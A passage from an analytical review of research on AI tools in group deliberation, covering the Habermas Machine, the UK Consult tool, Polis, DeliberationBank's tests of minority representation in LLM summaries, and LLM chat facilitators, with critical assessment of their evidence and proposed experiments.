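|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Evidence for the last three shifts is weaker than for the first two, and views on Brexit didn't shift. The groups may have moved together because the better arguments tended to persuade people wherever they considered them, roughly as Habermas hoped. But the same model also wrote the statements for every group. If its statements slightly favored lighter sentencing, they could have nudged 40 groups in the same direction, and the groups' agreement would look like independent confirmation.

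To check this, the researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the model's statements favoured it more than the group's own opinions did. They found no significant link (p = 0.152) and concluded in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". That conclusion is too strong, because a test with this many groups may have missed a small effect, and a slant in the choice of arguments might not show up on the position scale. The direction of the results is somewhat reassuring, since a model with a simple left-wing slant would be unlikely to increase national pride. Tsirtsis and colleagues later found that nine models moved people's posts in largely similar directions, which is a reason to repeat the check with newer systems.

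### What critique can repair

The critique stage is the machine's main protection against flattening. A member doesn't see the others' opinions, but she can check whether the group statement includes her point and use her critique to ask for it if it's missing.

There is good evidence that critiques improve the statements. In the three main cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To check whether people simply favoured a text they had spent more effort on, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people who all wrote critiques, but the machine received the critiques for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers allowed for length. The rise in the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that dissenters in particular used their critiques to influence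 the revision. The researchers also think that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

Revision can correct a statement only if dissenters are still taking part. In the compulsory-voting session, one participant disagreed with the majority to the end, and *habermas machine* reports that this person had stopped taking part by the time of the revision. The revised statements changed only minor details. The people most alienated by a first draft may be the most likely to drop out, which would leave the system with feedback only from those who were broadly content.

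Members also send their critiques only to the machine, so a nervous member doesn't have to argue with four others. But private input can still be uncomfortable. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a system in which junior members of a group sent their views privately to an AI agent, which paraphrased them and posted them to the group along with its own counterarguments. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. In interviews they said they felt less ownership of what the agent posted, and their seniors often discounted it because an AI had written it. When the agent posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less marginalised and no less safe. The problem may be milder with the Habermas Machine, because its groups were strangers of equal rank and its statements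 didn't pass on one person's message. A workplace that adopted the machine would be more like the groups in the 2026 study, since its members would differ in rank.

### Does the machine's neutrality sway people?

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry in a letter to the journal *Science* in May 2025, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They suspect that participants trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this impression may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and how DeepMind tuned the models. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. If they assumed an algorithm would be impartial, they may have endorsed the statements, and perhaps moved towards the group, partly out of deference.

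In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests testing whether people judge the same statement differently when they believe a machine wrote it. The experiment would be cheap to run, and it would separate people's response to the text from their response to its supposed author.

The bias could also run the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found an "AI penalty", with people expecting lower-quality discussion when AI facilitates it. If the British participants felt the same, the machine's statements won 56% of comparisons despite a bias against AI. But people's expectations may change once they see the system write a sensible paragraph about their own opinions, and those who dislike the idea most are less likely to sign up. Settling whether Cohen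 and Kugelberg's explanation is right would require an experiment that varies the label.

### Whether this counts as deliberation

Other critics would object to the machine even if its statements were perfectly faithful. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the procedure "deliberation without citizens". On their view, people deliberate by giving reasons to one another and answering the replies. The machine's users write and rank alone, and never answer one another. When one of them changes her mind, she has been persuaded by a text that a program selected because it predicted she would accept it, not by a fellow citizen.

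Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that DeepMind misunderstood him. In their reading, Habermas thinks honest discussion requires people to aim for agreement, since people who only want to impose their view aren't really discussing it. The discussion can still succeed if they don't reach agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together. If these readings are correct, the machine is misnamed, but it may still be useful. The complaint about missing replies is more serious because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads Habermas.

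That complaint is partly right. Members can learn one another's reasons through the group statement, which can include the teacher's argument about parents. But nobody can ask her whether she has seen it happen, or point out that parents also influence voters of 18. Talking made groups more accurate in Navajas and colleagues' experiment, but DeepMind's control groups only read one another's opinions. No condition let people talk for the same 15 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the machine does better or worse than conversation. Sætra notes that the researchers also didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may miss the relationships people build in person.

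Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine can't let a discussion end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable, because it must return a winning statement. He also argues that it treats this statement as the end of the process, whereas in a democracy any conclusion should stay open to challenge. His other objection is to how topics were chosen for the experiments. A language model wrote questions based on the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. As he accepts, this selection isn't part of the machine, and a group could supply its own question.

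In their article, Tessler and colleagues answer the main charge by writing that a group statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it describes a "settled disagreement" fairly. They use "common ground" to mean information that everyone accepts as a basis for later decisions, which may include the fact that the group disagrees. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by the same team, explains that a statement might describe what the group agrees on and what it doesn't, and so set the agenda for a vote or negotiation. Both works present the machine as one part of a larger process that people control.

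This reply rebuts the claim that the machine must manufacture agreement, but it is less convincing as a description of what the machine tends to do. The second model learned from people's rankings of statements, which reflected how far they agreed with each one. A candidate statement that accurately records a split competes on that basis with 15 others, some of which may appeal to both sides because they are vague. Nothing in the design favours the accurate statement. A group that wants its disagreements on record would do better to ask for them in the instructions than to rely on such a statement winning the election.

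### Other targets for a group statement

Several later systems have a different goal. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) aims for the statement that is best for the least satisfied member. Suppose one statement would score 9 out of 10 with four people and 2 with the fifth, and another would score 7 with the four and 6 with the fifth. The Habermas Machine's election would pick the first by four votes to one. The newer rule would pick the second because its lowest score is higher. The system applies this rule as it writes, treating each word or part of a word as a move in a game and searching for the sequence with the highest minimum score. It produced better results for the worst-off member than methods without this search, but the tests used language models to simulate the members' preferences. The rule also gives considerable control over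 the outcome to one person who rejects every reasonable text.

*Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes PROSE, a system that replaces the single group statement with a short list of statements designed to represent the group's opinions in proportion to their support. The researchers found that GPT-4o struggled to identify sets of people with similar views, so they used a separate step for that and asked the model to write a consensus statement only for a set that already agreed. Anyone who pastes a divided discussion into a chatbot and asks what the factions think may therefore get an unreliable answer.

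The Habermas Machine itself still needs an independent test with human groups, since its own developers carried out the citizens' assembly replication. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a trial in which participants vote on AI consensus statements during an online discussion. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment on AI-assisted deliberation at the University of Turku. An independent test of the Habermas Machine could include a comparison with people who simply talk, which DeepMind's experiments lacked.

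*Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that systems like the Habermas Machine still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how much these systems can do. This limit matters more in a public consultation with thousands of contributors than in a group of five. But the critique stage worked because members read the draft and objected to it. If the teacher's representative accepts a statement that mentions only "reservations", she may never learn that her point about parents was lost.

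## Summaries of thousands of public comments

The Habermas Machine could improve its first drafts because five people read each one and pointed out what was missing. Public consultations are much larger. UK government departments run about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds AI tools for civil servants. Hardly anyone reads every response to a large consultation, so if a summary leaves out a point, the officials who rely on it may never learn that anyone made it.

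In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Noveck argues that every act of compression determines what institutions learn. She wants AI summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and stay open to challenge by the people they describe. Whether a summary can do this depends partly on how the software turns the comments into text.

### How comments become a summary

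The simplest method is to put every response into one prompt and ask for a summary. In 2023, most models couldn't read that much text at once. For *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) therefore split residents' comments into batches, had Anthropic's Claude summarise each batch, and merged the summaries. Models can now read far more, but 100,000 responses of 50 words each would still be too much for many of them, at five million words.

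Splitting comments into batches can hide a point that quite a few people made. Suppose 20 of 10,000 respondents complain that benefit rules don't suit people with two part-time jobs. If an official divides the responses into 100 random batches, most of the 20 will be the only person in their batch to mention it. Each batch summary may drop a complaint that only one person in 100 made, and the model that merges the summaries will then have no record that 20 people made it.

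Consult, the UK government's tool, sorts responses into themes. A model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a model then labels each response with the themes that fit. *Consult*, a record published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the original responses.

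This avoids the batching problem, because a theme that 20 people raised gets a count of 20. But a theme is counted only if it is on the list. If the list includes "housing affordability" and nothing about part-time work, the tenant with two part-time jobs is counted only as someone who wants cheaper housing. Her comment is still in the database, but an official looking at the totals has no reason to search for it.

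### Votes instead of prose

Polis, an online platform developed from 2012 onwards, avoids much of this by having participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Polis uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses these to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. A second method divides the map into groups of people who voted alike. Polis then picks out the comments that best distinguish each group and those that every group supports.

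Looking for support in every group protects smaller groups from being outvoted. Suppose a town has a group of 800 people and another of 200. A bypass backed by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one has 74% support overall, while a new crossing backed by 70% of each group has 70%. A simple count would put the bypass first, but only the crossing has majority support in both groups.

Voting also separates how many people thought of a point from how many agree with it. In an ordinary consultation, a complaint about part-time work that only one tenant makes looks like a minority opinion. On Polis, hundreds of people who would never have thought to raise it could vote for her comment as she wrote it. This partly remedies the hidden-profile problem, in which groups overlook what only one member knows.

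Votes also leave out information, since a vote against a comment doesn't record the reason. Large conversations may have thousands of comments, and most people vote on fewer than 100, so over 90% of the vote table can be empty. People who vote early don't see later comments unless they return. The map also simplifies opinion, so two people who disagree about something few others care about may appear side by side.

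Polis originally did no language processing, so experts needed dozens of hours to turn its results into something a mayor could read. Small and colleagues tested whether Claude could help, using a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. They found that Claude's summaries agreed with their own analysis. But in one summary, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which doesn't show what the group believed. Its members might have rejected harsh penalties or denied that there was a crisis. A newer version of Claude, which could read all the comments at once, wrote more clearly that one group favoured treating addiction as a health issue, while the other agreed more with harsher sentences for drug users.

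The researchers also asked Claude to suggest new statements that residents might agree on. One was that "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Probably nobody in Bowling Green would vote against that, but it would give the council nothing to act on. In the real conversation, residents had agreed on more specific matters, such as traffic and internet access.

As safeguards, Small and colleagues proposed showing participants the summaries and asking for feedback. They also proposed having a model score how well a summary represented each comment, so that a human editor could look at the worst-represented ones. They suggested that a good summary should let its reader predict how people had voted, a demanding test that "we all want a thriving community" would fail.

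### The British government's tool

The Incubator for AI has published evaluations of Consult on three live consultations. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could add or remove ticks. The evaluations measure agreement with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × themes both chose / (themes Consult chose + themes the reviewer chose)

If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Identical choices score 1.

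| Consultation | Responses reviewers left unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry, England and Wales | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits, UK | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*. Consult sorted the water consultation's more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to the government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. For the benefits consultation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

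In the last two rows, Consult seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, and Incubator for AI concludes from the benefits evaluation that Consult's sorting is at least as good as a human process. That doesn't follow, because the reviewers started from Consult's answers. Two people who make different changes to the same starting point will usually end up closer to it than to each other, even if both were right to change it. For example, if Consult ticks A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D, each reviewer's F1 with Consult is 0.8, but their F1 with each other is only 0.67.

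Anchoring may raise Consult's score further, because reviewers saw its choices of theme when making their own. Reviewers of the benefits responses spent a median of 19 seconds on each, and leaving Consult's choices unchanged was the quickest option. They did spend longer on long answers and changed the themes for more of them, so they weren't simply approving them without reading. A fairer test would have some reviewers choose themes without seeing Consult's choices.

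In the reviewers' judgment, Consult more often missed part of what someone had said than attributed something extra to them. In Scotland, reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. In the benefits consultation, they added 19,047 and removed 6,498.

These errors had little effect on the ranking of themes, which Makinson and colleagues consider the main influence on policy. On one Scottish question, the top three themes were the same, as they report, but the first two swapped places. Consult counted its leading theme 318 times and the second 277 times, while the reviewers counted them 250 and 329 times, so an official relying on Consult would have been wrong about which theme was most common.

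Consult did worst with reasons that weren't on the list. In the Scottish consultation, it could label a response "Other" if the response raised a new theme, or "No Reason Given" if the response had no clear reason. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. When reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given" about a third of the time. Some of those respondents had given a reason that didn't fit the list, and Consult had recorded them as having none, which is a severe kind of flattening. The numbers overstate the problem somewhat, since reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity or because they had overlooked a theme on the list.

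The reviewers later recalled that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced first, and that the tool dropped them when it condensed that list. This is easier to fix than a failure to identify the themes at all. In the benefits consultation, officials worked from the uncondensed list, and reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as containing a theme that wasn't listed. The topics and procedures also differed, so the longer list may not account for all of the improvement.

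The Incubator for AI takes the 4.5% as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. That is reasonable, but 4.5% is still nearly 3,200 responses, and the percentage would be the same whether they contained one overlooked argument or hundreds of different ones. When comparing rankings, the evaluation also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, because small changes in their counts can move them several places. For a question with 100,000 answers, this would exclude a theme that 4,900 people raised.

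In a separate check, Consult's sorting was equally accurate for people with and without a disability or health condition. That matters in a consultation about disability benefits, but it doesn't show that Consult handles common and rare opinions equally well, because people with the same disability can hold very different opinions.

People would make mistakes too. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. Manual analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. As of September 2026, the team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned to release it more widely in 2027.

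### Scoring a summary against each person's opinion

A written summary may not capture what people think, even if their comments were sorted correctly. The largest test of this is DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, vaccination and refugees, the researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions.

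Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts the four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. It takes about 0.03 seconds for each pair of opinion and summary, so the researchers could score every summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

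They used the judge to compare 18 models. Average scores across the four measures ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622, with GPT-5 Mini first and the smallest model last. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Eleven models did better on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, perhaps because two clear sides are easier to summarise than many different experiences.

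### Two kinds of minority

The average could hide worse treatment of minority opinions, so the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the US and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who answered "yes" formed the self-described minority.

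A second test ignored what people believed about themselves and looked for opinions with unusual content. The researchers turned each opinion into an embedding and calculated its local outlier factor:

local outlier factor = average density around its neighbours / density around the opinion

Density is high where many opinions lie close together. A score of 2 means an opinion's 20 nearest neighbours are, on average, in areas twice as dense as its own. The researchers selected the 10% of opinions with the highest scores. On tariffs, they did this separately for supporters, opponents and people in between, so the selected opinions didn't come only from the losing side. Some came from people who shared a popular conclusion but reached it through unusual reasoning.

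| Group compared with everyone else | Lower representativeness on tariffs | Lower representativeness on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random selection | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The random selection shows that the gaps didn't arise merely from comparing a small group with a large one. The researchers then looked for unusual opinions on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036, with each of the 18 models averaging between 0.031 and 0.040. The stronger models had no clear advantage, though all 18 date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones might do better.

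The two minorities were mostly different people, so feeling unusual was a poor guide to having written something unusual. Among people in at least one minority, only about 9% on tariffs and 10% on AI were in both. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people who wrote about tariffs were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. For AI, the numbers are about 26 and 20.

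One self-described minority member wrote, as many others did, that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data. Another, who felt alone and unsupported, used AI as a judgment-free place to talk about post-traumatic stress. Two of the people with unusual opinions didn't think they were in a minority. One thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and the other used AI to help brew kombucha.

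The researchers suggest that the summaries neglect self-described minorities because these people express themselves less confidently or clearly, and neglect unusual opinions because models concentrate on common patterns. If the first explanation is right, a model may pass over an unclear comment in favour of a clearer one instead of correcting it. The tenant's remark about "the rent thing" could then be left out because of its wording or because of its unusual detail.

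Having a model tidy up each comment before another model summarises them all could harm the person who wanted more data, because that person's opinion was uncertainty, which tidying might remove.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on a handful of examples. Researchers could test it by varying only how hesitantly the same opinions are worded and checking whether the summaries represent the more hesitant versions less well.

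### How seriously to take the gaps

A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 is larger than it looks because of the scale. To combine ratings with comparisons, the researchers converted the five-point ratings so that 1 became 0.25 and 5 became 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point on the original scale, and 0.036 is a little under a third of a point. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.072 in their overall scores.

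The published averages also don't show how the loss was distributed. A gap of 0.03 could mean that the summaries represented every unusual opinion slightly worse, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that 6% of those opinions went from fully represented to completely missing while the rest were unaffected, which would silence people.

A fair summary should also produce some gap, since it has to spend more words on what 300 people said than on a comment about kombucha. The gap becomes synthesis bias if the summary is presented as covering the range of opinion and regularly leaves out the same kinds of people, or if the missing point would have mattered to the decision. DeliberationBank doesn't measure how much an opinion matters.

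The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is much better than the best general-purpose model, at about 0.20, but still too low to make the judge reliable about any one person. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so there is no measure of how well two people would agree, and nobody knows how close 0.48 is to the best possible result.

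Random errors by the judge should mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, and the tiny gaps for random groups suggest that they did. A consistent error wouldn't cancel out, so if the judge gave vague or strange opinions low scores even when the summary covered them, minorities would appear neglected when they had been represented fairly. The judge was also trained on ratings from people whose own opinions weren't included in the summaries. It learned to predict how well a summary matches the opinion of someone who wasn't consulted, which is related to how well it preserves a contributor's point but not quite the same.

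The most direct check would be to show the summaries to people with unusual opinions and ask whether their views are fairly represented. Until someone does that, the best guess is that models modestly under-represent minorities, since two very different ways of identifying a minority gave results in the same direction. The size of the gap is much less certain.

Researchers had two models summarise 500 and then 1,000 comments on tariffs and AI, and found that a comment's position in the list had no meaningful effect on how well it was represented. Scores went up and down from the beginning of the list to the end without any consistent trend. An earlier abstract had listed sensitivity to input order among the models' weaknesses, and the later text still mentions "order bias" in its list of contributions. The result covers only two models, but the study currently gives no good reason to think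 that responding early to a consultation is an advantage.

### When models talk without people

Two studies from 2026 look at information loss in discussions where every participant is a language model. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues into short facts and marked the facts whose omission could change how someone judged the issue. They gave each model agent some of the facts and a starting position, then let the agents discuss the issue for three rounds.

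By the last round, agents using GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, had dropped up to 72% of the important facts. Gemini 3 agents dropped 23–38% and Qwen 3.5 agents dropped 22–30%, depending on the material and on which agents could read one another's messages. Writing repeated rounds explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents wrote three rounds on the news issues without seeing each other's answers, they dropped 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% when they could all read one another's answers.

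The facts that survived tended to be more general, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly condensed), compared with 2.33 for the lost facts. Agents that Wan and colleagues told to be stubborn kept their opposing positions for longer but preserved hardly any more facts. A summary that carefully reports both sides of an argument could likewise omit the evidence on each side.

The figures can't be applied directly to summaries of public comments, because the agents were arguing with each other and nobody had asked them to produce a complete record. The measure also counted a fact as lost if no agent repeated it in the latest round, even if it was in earlier messages. A model could recover such a fact from the whole transcript but not from the closing statements alone. This is a practical reason to summarise from the full record, with people as well as with models. Wan and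 colleagues acknowledge that some compression is necessary and that their method doesn't yet separate harmless omissions from harmful ones.

The other study is Shao's replay of human discussions of a logic puzzle, in which simulated groups agreed far more often than the human groups they simulated. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached a consensus, depending on how Shao treated silent members and unsubmitted answers. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke. But the gap in agreement stayed similar, at 34 to 44 percentage points, whether Shao looked only at groups in which everyone had spoken or only at answers that people had submitted.

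In the model's chat mode, much of the agreement came from agents reading each other's messages. Agents gave identical answers in 87% of groups when they could see the messages and in 31% when they couldn't. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without communicating, because the agents tended to solve the familiar puzzle the same way. Agreement between copies of a model may therefore reflect their shared training, and adding more copies doesn't add independent opinions.

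Shao's result may not hold for questions of value, which are common in consultations. In a small follow-up with 20 students discussing AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the real ones. A larger study, *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026), simulated 1,980 discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies and also found that the agents' positions spread apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. But the GPT-4.1 agents in Wan's study converged on moral and political questions too. The results seem to depend heavily on how researchers set up the agents.

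None of these studies had a model summarise real public comments, so they can't show that Consult or any other summariser exaggerates agreement. But they show why a department shouldn't test its summariser on simulated respondents. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, the agents scored about as well as people on a standard measure of discussion quality, but they scored 6.5 on diversity of perspectives, compared with 18.8 for human groups. A summariser could represent everyone in such a test just because there were so few different opinions to leave out.

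## A chat facilitator that repeats people's proposals

In a live chat, a model's summaries can change the opinions they describe, because people read them while still making up their minds. This differs from a consultation, where officials read the summary after the public has finished writing. Google DeepMind studied this effect with chat facilitators, which guide a discussion without being a party to it. Its results suggest that a facilitator can give one member's unusual suggestion more weight by repeating it, which is the opposite of flattening.

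### Dividing real money in five minutes

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide $7,200 among nine real charities. They ran two experiments in November 2025 with 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice.

Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members divided a budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it privately again. The final splits determined the donations, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the total. A member who wanted to help one charity therefore had a reason to settle for a split that the other two members would also choose.

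The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each received the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second experiment, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. The summarising facilitator was told to recap members' views and point out overlaps and tensions, without suggesting figures of its own. The principles-based facilitator was told to speak only when it detected one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons.

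To measure consensus, Parisi and colleagues used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. In this experiment it compares two averages:

α = 1 − (average squared gap between members' figures for the same charity) / (average squared gap between any two of the group's nine figures)

consensus score = (300α + 100) / 4

In one published chat, the members began with splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30. The two averages are about 111 and 337.5, so α is 0.67 and the score is about 75. Identical splits score 100. But when everyone is close to an equal split, the second average is tiny, and members who almost agree can get a low score. For example, three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0.

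| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consensus before the chat | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Average consensus after the chat | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Facilitator's words per chat | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Members' messages per chat | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
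| Variance in messages between members | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, but there was hardly any room for improvement. Groups without a facilitator averaged about four points below the maximum at the end, and their median score was 100. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups that seriously disagree. The article describes the effects on consensus as consistently positive, but scores rose by 7.1 points both with the principles-based facilitator and without any facilitator.

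### Where the money went

Groups agreed about as closely as before, but on somewhat different splits. The Global Fund for Women lost the most in the second experiment. If we ignore the extra weight for agreement, the two shifts together cost it roughly $65. It still received $838 over both experiments, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share of the money.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators caused such shifts by restating the splits members proposed. Repeating an unusual figure could turn it into an anchor, much as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel pulled people's estimates towards it. It could also make the figure seem more legitimate, because a supposedly neutral party seems to treat it as a serious option.

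A chat from the first experiment shows how this might happen. Three people, called Bear, Badger and Alligator, were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Bear had chosen 40/40/20. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but added "I can definitely change". The facilitator repeated both splits but left out Alligator's offer to change. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to raise both animal charities to 50. The facilitator mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five messages within 86 seconds, and the orphans' charity ended up with nothing.

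The facilitator amplified Alligator's figure and played down the doubt that came with it. But the chat is weak evidence that repetition changed the result, because this group might well have reached 50/50/0 without any help. Badger also preferred the animal charities, the facilitator twice asked whether anyone wanted to give the orphans something, and all three participants seemed pleased afterwards.

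In another chat from the same experiment, a member called Elephant wanted to give one charity 70%, and Gorilla proposed a 40/30/30 split. The facilitator, this time Claude, restated only Gorilla's split in full and asked Elephant to confirm moving towards it. Elephant agreed. This suggests that repetition can also help a moderate proposal, not only an extreme one.

### Does repetition explain the shift?

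The first doubt is whether the shift was due to chance. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned the charity analysis in advance, and nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons. About one of those would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women are much stronger (p < 0.001) and would survive a standard correction for 18 tests.

However, the article doesn't make clear whether the test allowed for group members having just agreed with one another. If the test counted three people in perfect agreement as three independent pieces of evidence, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06. The comparison also used only the final splits. Each group discussed each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition, and those with a facilitator may have liked it less from the start. The private splits from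 before the chats could show whether they did.

Even if the shift is real, the facilitator amplifying outliers doesn't easily explain it, because an unusual figure can be above the others as well as below them. Suppose a facilitator moves every group a tenth of the way towards its most unusual figure. If that figure is 30 points above the others in half the groups and 30 points below in the rest, each group moves three points but the average doesn't change. To lower the average by 5.5 points, the unusual figures would have to be 55 points below the others on average, or 22 points below if groups moved a quarter of the way. Amplification should mainly make the final splits vary more from group to group, which researchers could check in the existing data.

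Parisi and colleagues also point out that shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's splits varied more. That fits their explanation, since those charities have more outliers, but chance would produce the same pattern. With 75 groups in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.16 times the standard deviation between groups, so a charity whose shares vary twice as much will show chance differences twice as large.

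The comparison between the two facilitators fits the explanation less well. If restating caused the shift, the summarising facilitator should have produced the larger one, because recapping was its main job and it wrote about 50% more. Instead, the principles-based facilitator produced the larger shift, though the gap is only 1.7 points and may be due to chance. The principles-based facilitator also repeated some suggestions, so a count of restated splits would be better evidence than its instructions. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more recapping causes more steering.

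Other explanations fit at least as well. The principles-based facilitator most often detected agreement without reasons, and it usually responded by asking whether the members really agreed. Such questions might have hurt a charity whose work people found hard to describe. In one unfacilitated chat, a member called the women's charity "too vague" and asked what the money would pay for. If facilitators prompted more of these doubts, they could have lowered the charity's share without repeating anyone's figures.

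The reward for agreement could also explain the facilitator's effect. People who gain influence by matching one another need a figure they can all settle on, and the one most recently on everybody's screen is an obvious choice. They could choose it even if they didn't think it was fair and it hadn't shifted their own judgment. If so, the same facilitator might have less effect in a meeting that doesn't reward unanimity.

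Facilitators can also introduce figures of their own. GPT-5 mini opened one chat in the first experiment by offering three splits, and one member replied "option b". The facilitator then kept averaging people's proposals into new splits that nobody had suggested. Near the end, a member, Swan, clarified that the rainforest charity should get 20%, but the facilitator's last calculation listed Swan's figure as 40%. An average like this looks impartial, and a group that is short of time may not check it.

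### How to test restating on its own

To find out whether repetition matters, researchers would have to control what the facilitator repeats. They could identify the most unusual split in each group from the private figures, before anyone has spoken. Once the member has proposed that split in the chat, the facilitator would post one message of a fixed length, chosen at random from four types:

1. the unusual split, with its author's name;
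2. the split closest to the group's average, with its author's name;
3. the reasons members have given, without figures;
4. a reminder of the time left.

If repeating a figure anchors people, groups that see the first message should finish closer to the unusual split than groups that see the fourth, and groups that see the second should finish closer to the average. The third message would show whether a recap without numbers has any effect. The main measure should be how far the other two members move towards the chosen split, with each group counted once. Measuring movement towards the split keeps high and low outliers from cancelling out.

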